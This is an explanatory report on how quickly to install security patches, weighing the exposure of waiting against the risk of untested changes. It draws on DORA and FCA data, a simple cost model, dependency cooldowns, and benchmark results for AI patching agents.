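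The opposing view is that urgent changes are risky because staff shorten or skip steps that serve a purpose. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, warns of this in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). It says emergency changes leave little room for error and can amplify a firm's existing weaknesses.

Both views could be right, since working quickly every day is different from suddenly having to hurry.

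### Fast teams report fewer failures

The evidence for frequent small changes comes mainly from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme owned by Google Cloud since 2018. In DevOps, developers and the staff who run their software share responsibility for it. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, covers the sixth year of surveys, which had by then reached more than 31,000 professionals.

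DORA asked respondents how often their organisation releases changes to the main application they work on, how long finished code takes to go live, how long it takes to restore service after a failure, and what percentage of changes degrade the service and need a repair. DORA calls that percentage the change failure rate. It then grouped respondents who gave similar answers.

| Group | Share of respondents | Releases | Time to restore service | Median change failure rate |
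|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 20% | Several a day | Under an hour | 0–15% |
| High | 23% | Daily to weekly | Under a day | 0–15% |
| Medium | 44% | Weekly to monthly | Under a day | 0–15% |
| Low | 12% | Monthly to six-monthly | A week to a month | 46–60% |

The slowest group had far more failures per release than the other three, which all had the same median. A team that released once a month typically had a failure rate in the same band as one that released several times a day.

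Measuring failures per release also makes teams that release small changes look better. Suppose a team makes 20 changes, each with a 1% chance of being faulty. If it releases them one at a time, about 1% of its releases will fail. If it releases all 20 together, that release has an 18% chance of failing. The expected number of faulty changes is 0.2 in both cases, so part of the fast teams' advantage may come only from putting fewer changes in each release.

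DORA's estimates imply that elite teams have more failures a year than low-performing teams but less disruption in total. DORA assumes that an elite team releases 1,460 times a year with a 7.5% failure rate, and a low-performing team seven times with a 53% failure rate. The elite team would then have about 110 failures a year, and the low-performing team about four. Because the elite team restores service within an hour, it would have at most 110 hours of disruption a year, compared with roughly 600 to 2,700 hours for the other team. A hospital laboratory might still prefer not to have 110 short failures a year. (DORA's headline claim that elite teams recover 2,604 times faster counts a month as 5,040 hours. A month has about 730 hours, so the figure should be about 450.)

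Even a large, real difference in failures wouldn't show that speed makes a team safer. A team with thorough automated tests can release quickly because the tests take minutes, and it has few failures because the tests catch faults. Ordering another team to release just as quickly would not give it those tests. Respondents also reported their own failure rates, and people on a well-run team may recall fewer failures than it had.

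DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. About 40% of respondents were in two groups whose teams were both fast and stable. But speed was neither necessary for stability nor enough to produce it. Another 15% belonged to a group DORA calls "stable and methodical", whose teams released slowly, had stable systems and reported little burnout. A further 11% released regularly, but on unstable systems that kept them busy with unplanned repairs.

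### Emergency changes at 23 financial firms

The FCA's study comes closest to directly comparing emergency and ordinary changes. Its change and incident records, from 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms, are better evidence of failure rates than survey answers.

| Type of change | Changes in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
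| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Emergency changes caused incidents slightly less often than the average change, but major changes raise that average. The FCA's incident counts imply a rate of about 1.4% for changes that were neither major nor emergency, assuming the categories don't overlap. The rate for emergency changes was 1.5%, and the difference is too small to mean much. If shortened approval and testing made changes much more dangerous, the difference should have been larger.

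Urgent security patches could still be riskier than these figures suggest. The FCA counts them as emergency changes, along with repairs made during an outage, and gives no separate rate for patches. It points out that staff may already have an incident open when they make an emergency repair. If the repair fails, they might record the failure under that incident instead of opening a new one. A patch for a flaw that nobody has attacked usually has no open incident to record a failure under, so its true failure rate could be above 1.5%.

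Emergency changes were also rare, at 3 to 5% of all changes, and the FCA suggests that firms may have handled them with particular care. Firms would find it harder to give every urgent patch that attention if emergencies made up a fifth of all changes, as they nearly did at some firms.

Firms that relied more on old technology made more emergency changes, and a higher share of those changes caused incidents. People who worry about short deadlines have this situation in mind, and an average across 23 firms can hide it.

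The same study gives some support to frequent change. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer or less serious failures than those with longer release cycles. But firms that did more of their development with DevOps methods had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA drew no conclusion from the DevOps result because the sample was small. The study covered only 23 firms, so its finding about frequent releases also warrants some caution.

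Failed changes also tend to be serious. They caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of those that firms rated high severity. Changes by outside suppliers caused 22% of the supplier incidents that firms reported to the FCA. These shares are a good reason to test changes well, but they don't show that waiting is safer, because the hospital will have to install the libfold patch eventually and it can break the blood analyser then too.

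### Do approval boards prevent failures?

Many organisations use a change advisory board, a group from outside a team that approves or rejects the team's proposed changes. In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents whose organisations required approval from this kind of group or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group.

That number is weaker evidence against boards than it seems, because three of the four measures that define the group concern time. A board that only slowed changes down would push a team towards the group without causing any failures. DORA also notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so failures may be a cause of boards as well as a result of them.

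DORA's more relevant finding is that formal approval was not linked to lower failure rates. One sentence in the 2019 report says earlier research found a negative correlation between formal approval and failure rates, which would mean that teams with approval boards had fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph cites the same research as finding no such benefit. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a harsher verdict from a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Gene Kim, who called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Their complaint is about delay, since the same passage reports no correlation with failure rates.

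DORA's survey could easily have missed a modest benefit, because its best band for failure rates runs from 0 to 15%. All the FCA's rates, from 1.5% to 3.8%, would fall within that band. The two organisations define failure differently, but a firm whose rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% would probably still give DORA the same answer.

The FCA suspects that many boards do more to keep changes from interfering with each other than to check their quality. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected no changes in 2019. Yet major changes caused incidents more than twice as often as the average change. Major changes might have failed even more often without boards, because staff may prepare more carefully if they expect questions.

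DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that change-approval boards still coordinate teams and decide when speed is worth a business risk, while colleagues and automated tests review individual changes. It warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects. A colleague who maintains the laboratory system is more likely than a board member to know about the blood analyser.

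### What happens when AI doubles the number of changes

Because of AI, researchers can now watch teams speed up, which is more informative than comparing fast teams with slow ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

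The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. That is encouraging, because a team that had doubled its output by being careless would probably have had to undo a larger share of its work. But the number of reverts still rose, because developers made more pull requests overall. The researchers estimate that AI use raised the number of pull requests per developer by 80% and the number of reverts by 40%.

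Reverts are also an incomplete measure of harm. Developers often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, and they won't revert a change because of a fault that nobody has noticed. Microsoft's July fix would have counted as a success for more than three months. The libfold volunteers might never revert the patch that stopped the hospital's blood results, because it works as they intended. Reverts miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

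Bug fixes grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier level. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. But in the two weeks after each AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but quality could still be declining slowly.

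People were checking less of the code by the end. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend across 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes without AI, the figure was 46%.

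He and colleagues studied a company that was unusually well placed to speed up, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, developers produced about 44% more pull requests after adopting AI. In older repositories, the gain was about 12%, which could be due to chance. The study therefore provides little evidence about fast change on old systems, where the FCA found emergency changes most likely to fail. The developers also had ten months to adjust and did not have to finish any particular change within three days.

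DORA's surveys, however, have linked greater AI use to less stable software delivery. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% increase in delivery instability (failed releases and unplanned releases to repair problems) and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the amount of change a team can deliver. In 2025, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. The two years' figures aren't directly comparable because the 2025 effects are in standard deviations from the mean, according to the programme's leader, Nathen Harvey, who spoke to TechTarget.

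DORA also looked for evidence that failures matter less when AI helps teams repair them quickly, a common defence of fast development, and found none. Instability did as much harm to products, and was as closely linked to burnout, among heavy AI users as among others. The survey dates from mid-2025, when 61% of respondents had never used AI agents that work on their own, so it may describe current teams poorly.

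More recent figures are mixed and come mainly from companies with something to sell. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in the company's 2026 data. If that were typical, the flat revert share would be a very poor guide to safety. But Faros sells software for tracking engineering performance, so its figure needs support from a source with less to gain. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, reports more encouraging results. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), analysed more than 22 million automated workflows from August. The share that succeeded on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were running more checks each time. But most teams weren't releasing any faster, and code that passes its tests can still fail in use.

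Companies can adapt their checks to a higher volume of changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify revised its testing, monitoring and ability to roll changes back after AI helped it more than double its monthly code changes. Spotify chose to make these revisions, which would not have followed automatically from working faster.

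### What applies to an urgent patch

The best-supported lesson for urgent patches is to cut the wait for outside approval before cutting tests. If the hospital's board meets every two weeks, a patch can wait up to 14 days for an approval that is almost always granted. A colleague who knows the laboratory system could review it the same day. Someone would still have to check that the reboot doesn't fall in the middle of a clinic, but a phone call is enough for that. The evidence from DORA and the FCA suggests that the hospital would lose little safety and gain several days, some of which it could spend on testing. Neither source shows that patches would fail less often.

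DORA also recommends making the regular process fast and reliable enough for emergencies. The failures at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare support this advice, because both companies had a separate fast route with fewer checks. If a hospital uses the same automated tests and rollback procedure for routine monthly patches as for urgent ones, it can discover a faulty rollback before an emergency.

The argument for small changes applies only partly to the hospital. DORA mostly studied teams that write their own software and can split a large change into small ones. The hospital can't split a Windows update that contains hundreds of fixes. But it can install each update as it arrives instead of saving up three months' worth, so staff have fewer possible causes to investigate when something breaks.

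None of this research suggests that a short deadline is harmless to a team that normally works slowly. Suppose one hospital has automated tests that take two hours, and another relies on staff who need five days to test by hand. With a three-day deadline, the first hospital can finish its tests, but the second has to skip two fifths of its testing. The experiments on hurried testers are a better guide to what would happen at the second hospital than DORA's findings on elite teams. Many organisations are probably closer to the second hospital. In the FCA's study, firms still relied heavily on manual testing, and more than 90% used some outdated technology.

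Those organisations need to automate their tests before the next emergency, and should expect some trouble while they do it. The FCA found that firms whose arrangements for managing change were more than a year old had fewer failures than firms with newer ones. This may be because well-run firms have less reason to reorganise, or because staff make more mistakes with an unfamiliar process. Such mistakes would be a problem for an agency that rewrote its procedures this summer to meet CISA's December deadlines.

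## When is waiting to test worth the exposure?

Even without a deadline, a hospital that needs five days to test a patch by hand might be wrong to take all five. It has to weigh the faults it would find by testing longer against the attacks it would be open to in the meantime.

### Ten days or thirty

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) puts this trade-off into a formula. It assumes that the chance of an undiscovered fault falls as other people install the patch and report problems, while the chance of a breach rises as attackers share their tools. If installation itself costs almost nothing, an administrator should install the patch once the expected cost of a fault (its chance multiplied by its cost) is no greater than the expected cost of a breach. For example, if a breach costs five times as much as a bad patch, the administrator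 should install once a fault is no more than five times as likely as a breach.

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to learn how quickly faults in patches come to light. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18%. Half of the problems became known within 17.5 days, though one took 500. The curve of problems over time bent at about 10 and 30 days, so the researchers recommended patching at one of those points.

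Twenty faulty patches are too few to locate such bends reliably, as Beattie and colleagues acknowledged. They also counted some patches as faulty for longer than the patches did harm. They treated one Microsoft patch as bad from the start, although it caused no trouble for four months, until it clashed with a newly released service pack. Shostack, who co-wrote the study, added in a mailing-list post about it, *Microsoft and Security*, that administrators remember bad patches and forget good ones. Administrators may therefore overestimate the risk.

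A bigger weakness is that the recommended delays of 10 and 30 days come only from the data on faulty patches. Beattie and colleagues had no usable figures for the chance of a breach and left each administrator to estimate it, so they would have recommended the same delays whether attackers needed a day or a year to exploit a flaw.

Waiting to test a patch was less risky in 2002. An earlier study by Browne and colleagues had found that attacks peaked long after a patch came out. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that organisations may now have only hours to patch, far less than the ten days Beattie and colleagues recommended waiting.

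Beattie and colleagues also mention in a footnote that the advice would work much less well if everybody followed it. They left local testing out of their calculations, so their administrator only waits for other people to have problems. The hospital could wait a year without anyone elsewhere reporting that the patch breaks its blood analyser.

### What a month's delay costs against skilled attackers

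*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) uses dates of real attacks, which the 2002 study lacked. It covers more than 350 campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. More than half of the campaigns used no software vulnerability, and most of those relied on deceptive emails. Of the 162 that did, 119 used only vulnerabilities that were already public.

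The researchers then took five common products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, and worked out which version a company would have run each month from 2008 to 2020 under different update strategies. They counted the company as compromised if a campaign exploited a flaw in that version.

| Strategy | Updates installed | Chance of compromise if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
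| Every update, one month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only updates for published flaws, one month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every update, three months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only updates for published flaws, three months late | 44 | 74–76% |
| Every update, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only updates for published flaws, seven months late | 44 | 85–86% |

The results are ranges because most reports give only the month of an attack. The lower figure applies if the company updated before an attack in the same month, and the higher figure applies if it updated afterwards.

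A company that needed a month for regression testing could install only the updates that fixed published flaws, about 12% of the total, and face nearly the same risk as if it installed every update. It could spend the time saved on testing those 44 updates.

The study is much less informative about short delays. A company that tests for three days falls somewhere between 22% and 58%, and the study's monthly dates are too coarse to narrow that range. The percentages are also upper bounds, because Di Tizio and colleagues assumed that each campaign, once begun, continued until 2020. Replaying old attacks also doesn't account for how attackers might respond to a new strategy. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models attackers who choose which flaws to develop exploits for, but it uses synthetic data.

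In *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, Massacci and Di Tizio (2023) drew a more combative conclusion from the same data. They called the advice to keep all software up to date "security theatre" and argued for a right not to update. Their complaint about bundling security fixes with other changes is persuasive. One WhatsApp update fixed a critical flaw that the spyware company NSO Group had exploited, but its release note mentioned only sticker size. A user who wanted only security fixes would have had no reason to install it.

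But their figures do show a benefit from updating. A company that updated only for published flaws still installed 44 updates, and its chance of compromise rose from roughly 64% to 85% when it took seven months to update instead of one.

### A small model of the trade-off

A simple formula shows how the speed of testing changes the answer. Suppose the hospital tests a patch for t days and then installs it everywhere. Its expected cost is:

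C(t) = h·B·t + p·F·e^(−t/τ)

The first part is the cost of exposure, where h is the daily chance that an attacker breaks in through the flaw and B is the cost of a breach. The second part is the cost of a bad patch, where p is the chance that the patch is faulty and F is the cost of the failure. Tau (τ) measures how slow the tests are. After τ days of testing, about 37% of the original risk of a fault remains, and after 2τ days, about 14%.

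Each extra day of testing adds h·B to the cost of exposure. It also lowers the expected cost of a bad patch, but by less each day, because the tests have already found the easier faults. The hospital should stop when the two amounts are equal:

h·B = (p·F/τ)·e^(−t/τ)

Solving for t gives the best wait:

t = τ·ln(p·F/(τ·h·B))

If the result is negative, even the first hour of testing adds more risk through exposure than it removes, so the hospital should install the patch immediately.

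In this illustrative example, a patch has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a breach costs five times as much as a failed patch (p = 0.05, F = 1, B = 5). The table compares slow tests (τ = 2 days) with fast ones (τ = 0.1 day, or 2.4 hours). Costs are in units of one failed patch, so installing without testing has an expected cost of 0.050.

| Daily chance of a breach | Best wait, slow tests | Expected cost | Best wait, fast tests | Expected cost |
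|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 days | 0.026 | 11 hours | 0.003 |
| 1% | None | 0.050 | 5.5 hours | 0.017 |
| 10% | None | 0.050 | None | 0.050 |

When the daily chance of a breach rises from 0.1% to 1%, slow tests are no longer worth running. A hospital that still tested for its usual 3.2 days would have an expected loss of 0.171, more than three times the expected loss from installing the patch untested. But a hospital with fast tests should still run them for 5.5 hours, which cuts the expected loss by two thirds.

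Fast tests also become more valuable as the daily risk rises, up to a point. Replacing slow tests with fast ones saves 0.023 per patch at a daily risk of 0.1%, and 0.033 at 1%. At 10% it saves nothing, because even the fast tests take too long to be worth waiting for.

By the same formula, waiting for other users to find the faults is harder to justify than testing the patch yourself. In the 2002 data, about 18% of patches were faulty and half of the problems emerged within 17.5 days, so τ is about 25 days. With the illustrative costs and a daily risk of 0.1%, the best wait is about nine days. That is close to the old advice, but only by coincidence, because the costs are invented. If the daily risk doubles to 0.2%, the best wait is zero. At that higher risk, a hospital that tests the same patch itself, with a τ of two days, should still test for more than four days.

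Beattie and colleagues' rule of patching when the two risks cross can also fail to minimise the total risk, which was their reason for recommending it. The total is lowest when waiting another day adds as much risk as it removes, which may happen at a different time. With slow tests and a daily risk of 1%, the two risks cross after about 17 hours, and waiting until then makes the total 40% higher than installing at once.

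Waiting without testing is worse still, since it adds exposure and finds no faults. At a daily risk of 1%, one day in a queue for approval adds 0.05 to the expected loss, as much as skipping the tests altogether. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations measure how long their patches take and work out which safeguards are critical and which are "the result of bureaucratic inertia".

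### What the model leaves out

The daily chance of a breach is rarely constant. It may be tiny until someone publishes an exploit and then jump within hours, so staff can repeat the comparison whenever they learn something new. If an attack begins on the second day of a planned three-day test, they should ask whether the remaining tests are still worth the exposure.

Some faults will escape any test the hospital can run. They do the same harm whether it installs the patch today or next week, so p should include only the faults its tests could find. A hospital that used the total rate of faulty patches would wait too long.

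Patches also share the same testers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models patching as a queue and finds that congestion adds to the risk. Suppose five other patches, each for a flaw with a daily risk of 0.1%, are waiting behind the first. A day spent testing the first patch then exposes the hospital to six flaws, for an expected loss of 0.030. The first day of slow testing prevents at most 0.025 of loss, so the best wait for that patch falls from 3.2 days to zero. A backlog can therefore make it rational to skip a test that would normally be worthwhile.

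More elaborate models exist, but an operator still has to estimate its own chance of a breach, as in 2002, and that is the number it is least likely to know. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treat each new patch as a shock to both the confidentiality and the availability of a firm's systems, and note that using their model in practice requires details such as how critical each system is to the business. *VulnGym* (2026) simulates attacks on a network under different patching policies, and lets users estimate patching times from their own past work.

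A rough estimate of the daily risk can be enough, because when tests are fast, the best wait changes slowly as the risk rises. The hospital should run its fast tests for 11 hours if the daily risk is 0.1%, and for 5.5 hours if it is 1%. If staff can't tell which figure is right, they could test for about eight hours, which would be only slightly worse than the best wait in either case.

### Buying time with a mitigation

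The hospital can also reduce the risk while it tests. Suppose a filter blocks nine out of ten attacks, cutting the daily risk from 1% to 0.1%. With slow tests, the best wait rises from zero to 3.2 days, and the expected loss falls from 0.050 to 0.026.

A filter can break things too. In this example, it is worth using only if it has less than about a 2.4% chance of causing a failure as harmful as one from a bad patch. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 happened while engineers were deploying this sort of protection. A hospital filter that blocked malformed compressed files might also stop the blood analyser's files, as the libfold patch did. However, staff can usually remove a filter faster than they can roll back a patch.

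During the PHP2Shell emergency, security companies offered filters for this purpose. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026), published two days after the PHP patches, advertised free rules to block known exploits while teams tested compatibility, arranged a maintenance window or waited for a hosting company to update. CrowdSec sells security products, but it also told customers they still had to install the update. Rules for known exploits may miss a new variant, so the nine-in-ten figure could fall quickly once attackers study the filter.

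A mitigation deployed before disclosure can protect one company's customers while raising the risk for everyone else. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* warns that deploying one too early can expose a secret vulnerability. A new filter rule gives attackers a hint about where the flaw is, and operators without the filter may not yet have a patch to install.

Switching off the affected service is another way to make time for testing. Beattie and colleagues didn't consider it, because they thought that anyone who could do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. That seems too strict, since the hospital could manage without patient uploads for an afternoon while staff tested.

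### When a failure can injure someone

A faulty patch in a billing program costs money, but one in an infusion pump or a chemical plant's control system could hurt people. In the model, this raises F, the harm from a failed patch. If F is 20 units instead of one, and the harm from a breach is still five, the best wait at a daily risk of 1% rises from zero to 4.6 days, even with slow tests.

Patches for dangerous equipment shouldn't always wait, though, because an attacker who takes over the pump could hurt people too, which raises B. If both costs rise by the same factor, the best wait doesn't change. The right wait depends on whether a faulty patch would do more harm than an attacker, which can differ between two machines on the same ward. A patch that makes a scanner restart is usually just a nuisance, but one that makes an analyser report wrong blood values without an error message could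 be worse than most attacks, because doctors would act on the results.

Expected cost is also a poor guide when the harm is an injury. It equates a 1% chance of a death with a certain but smaller loss, and many hospitals would reject that trade. They could instead require staff to complete a minimum set of tests whatever the deadline, and reduce the risk of attack in the meantime by other means, such as taking the pump off the network. If they can't isolate the pump and attacks have begun, neither waiting nor patching early is safe, and someone with clinical responsibility has to weigh the danger of an attack against the danger of an untested patch.

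Operators may also have less freedom to decide when to patch. Beattie and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration required systems certified for certain medical purposes to have known configurations, which delayed patches. The case for waiting longer to patch such equipment rests mostly on this kind of reasoning. Proper evidence would compare injuries from faulty patches with injuries from attacks on unpatched machines.

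### When the update itself may be the attack

Waiting to install routine updates can also protect against malicious releases. Most programs rely on dependencies, packages of other people's code that developers download from public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password, they can publish a malicious version under a trusted name, and automatic update tools may install it within minutes. In September 2025, an attacker did this to chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the malicious versions were online for about two hours.

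A dependency cooldown is a rule that nobody in the organisation installs a new release until it has been public for a set time. If an update fixes no vulnerability, keeping the old version for another week adds almost no exposure. In the model, h is close to zero and almost all the risk comes from the new release.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases between 2018 and 2026. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict cooldown, or wait before installing a new release, would have kept out 36 of them if it lasted one day and 40 if it lasted seven. William Woodruff, who popularised the idea in November 2025, found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). Both samples include only attacks that somebody discovered.

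The practice of delaying routine updates has spread quickly. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day delay the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, but exempted security updates (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Before that change, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had already adopted a delay. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Many of these projects probably didn't calculate that number. Warnings from security-checking tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and Nesbitt notes that one such tool, zizmor, flags any delay under seven days by default.

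Some critics object that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that they turn everyone else into unpaid testers, whose machines attackers break into first. It proposes that registries hold back every new release for a few days while automated scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian already does something similar by making packages wait two to ten days before they move from its unstable branch to its testing branch.

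This is the same problem Beattie and colleagues mentioned in their footnote, but it may be less serious here because scanners can examine a malicious package without anyone installing it. How well cooldowns would work if everyone adopted them depends on how many past attacks came to light through scanners rather than victims. A central queue would also protect people who never configure anything, so it is the better design if registries are willing to run it.

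insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, makes a different objection, which is that attackers would adapt. They could write code that stays dormant until the cooldown ends. GitHub concedes that cooldowns do little against such backdoors. The backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils, which a malicious maintainer had planted, went unnoticed for about five weeks. insanitybit would rather limit what packages can do during installation, so that a malicious one can't read passwords or send them over the internet. That would help on the first day as well as the eighth, but a developer can turn on a cooldown with one line of configuration while waiting for better protection.

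The exemption for security updates is the hardest part to get right. As insanitybit points out, an attacker who controls a package could report a false vulnerability in the old version so that update tools install the malicious new version without waiting. But a genuine fix without a CVE number looks like a routine update and has to wait. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting can't create trust. Sonatype sells a competing product that blocks suspicious releases, but the objection is sound.

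Automatic checks of a release's origin don't fully solve this either. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional rule in pnpm, a tool that installs npm packages, which rejects any release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. The rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 of those cases, the cause was a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the semver package. In the registry's records, that fix had the same warning sign as a release from a stolen account. Someone has to contact the maintainer or read the code to tell them apart, and may have only a few hours if the fix is urgent.

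## How good are the patches that AI agents write, and what do ordinary tests miss?

Fast tests help an operator meet a deadline only if they catch the faults that matter. Researchers have studied this closely for patches that AI agents write. The best agents nearly always stop the attack they are shown, for a few dollars per patch, but they are much less reliable at removing the underlying fault without breaking something else.

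### Who uses patching agents

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for patching agents, from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in C and Java programs without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain that the organisers wrote most of the 63 planted vulnerabilities so that AI models could not have seen the fixes in training. The systems also found 25 real, previously unknown flaws and patched 12 of them.

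Outside the competition, people usually check the patches. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced its patching agent CodeMender, human researchers were reviewing every patch before sending it to a project. TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* reports 72 accepted security fixes in the first six months. Google began offering CodeMender to customers in July 2026. Tarre's (2026) *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities* says the tool drafts fixes for the customer's developers to review. Poireault's (2026) *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* adds that the tool builds and runs exploits in an isolated environment to confirm that a flaw is real.

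OpenAI's programme Patch the Planet pairs its models with engineers from the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that open-source projects had merged 37 of the programme's patches by late June 2026. The merged work includes new tests and features, so fewer than 37 may be security fixes. The first sprint covered 19 projects and lasted five days (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers reviewed every security issue by hand because the models also produce many false positives. The projects' maintainers decide which patches to use.

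*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that defensive agents are less autonomous than offensive ones because they often need a person's approval. Attackers have no such approval step, which puts pressure on defenders to remove the reviewer. That would be reasonable only if automatic checks could do the reviewer's job.

### How PatchBench tests a patch

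In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first examined an older benchmark, SEC-bench, which has 300 tasks based on public flaws in C and C++ programs. An agent passes a task if its patch stops the original proof-of-concept input from triggering the flaw. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks.

Part of that success may have come from memorisation. About a quarter of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' fixes, which were public and could have been in the training data. But a close match doesn't prove that the model memorised the fix, because a simple flaw may have only one obvious solution.

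The agents also tended to edit the code where the program crashed. A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, and 81% of Codex's patches changed one of them. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside those functions, but 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function in the crash report.

Shen and colleagues designed PatchBench to make both shortcuts fail. Its 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects, and in every one the developers' fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each flaw into the newest version of the program that could still contain it, then renamed variables, restructured loops and made similar changes that didn't alter the program's behaviour, so a memorised patch would no longer fit. For the three agents they rechecked, the share of patches that closely resembled the known fix fell to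 between 0% and 1.4%.

They also prepared a reference patch for each task by hand. Some official fixes did not remove the cause of the flaw, so they dropped those tasks.

Each of the 11 agents received the program's code, a crash report, the proof-of-concept input and the commands for building and running the program. Agents had no web access, and most had a budget of $5 per task. Shen and colleagues then validated the patches at three levels:

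1. The original proof-of-concept input must no longer trigger the flaw.
2. Variants of that input must not trigger it either. The researchers produced them by fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of altered inputs. Twenty minutes of fuzzing typically yielded dozens of variants.
3. The program must still behave correctly on harmless inputs. It must trigger no new memory errors, give the same output as the program with the reference patch, and pass the project's unit tests.

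The table shows seven of the 11 agents, with the models they ran in brackets. OpenHands is an open-source agent, and Atlantis and RoboDuck competed in the AI Cyber Challenge.

| Agent | Stops original input | Stops variants too | Keeps correct behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
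| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.8) | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (both models) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original input, but only 45.3% passed every check. The first figure is also a poor basis for choosing an agent. OpenHands stopped far more attacks with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer good patches.

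The results also show that a patch can pass the two usual checks, a proof-of-concept input and unit tests, and still be faulty. Codex's patches stopped the proof-of-concept input in 207 tasks, but 81 of those patches failed a later check. Its patches failed the unit tests in only 22 tasks, so unit tests caught at most 22 of the 81. At least 59 faulty patches therefore passed both usual checks, about a third of all the patches that passed both.

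Comparing the program's output caught many of the rest. Without that comparison, Codex's success rate would have been 8.5 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all were faulty.

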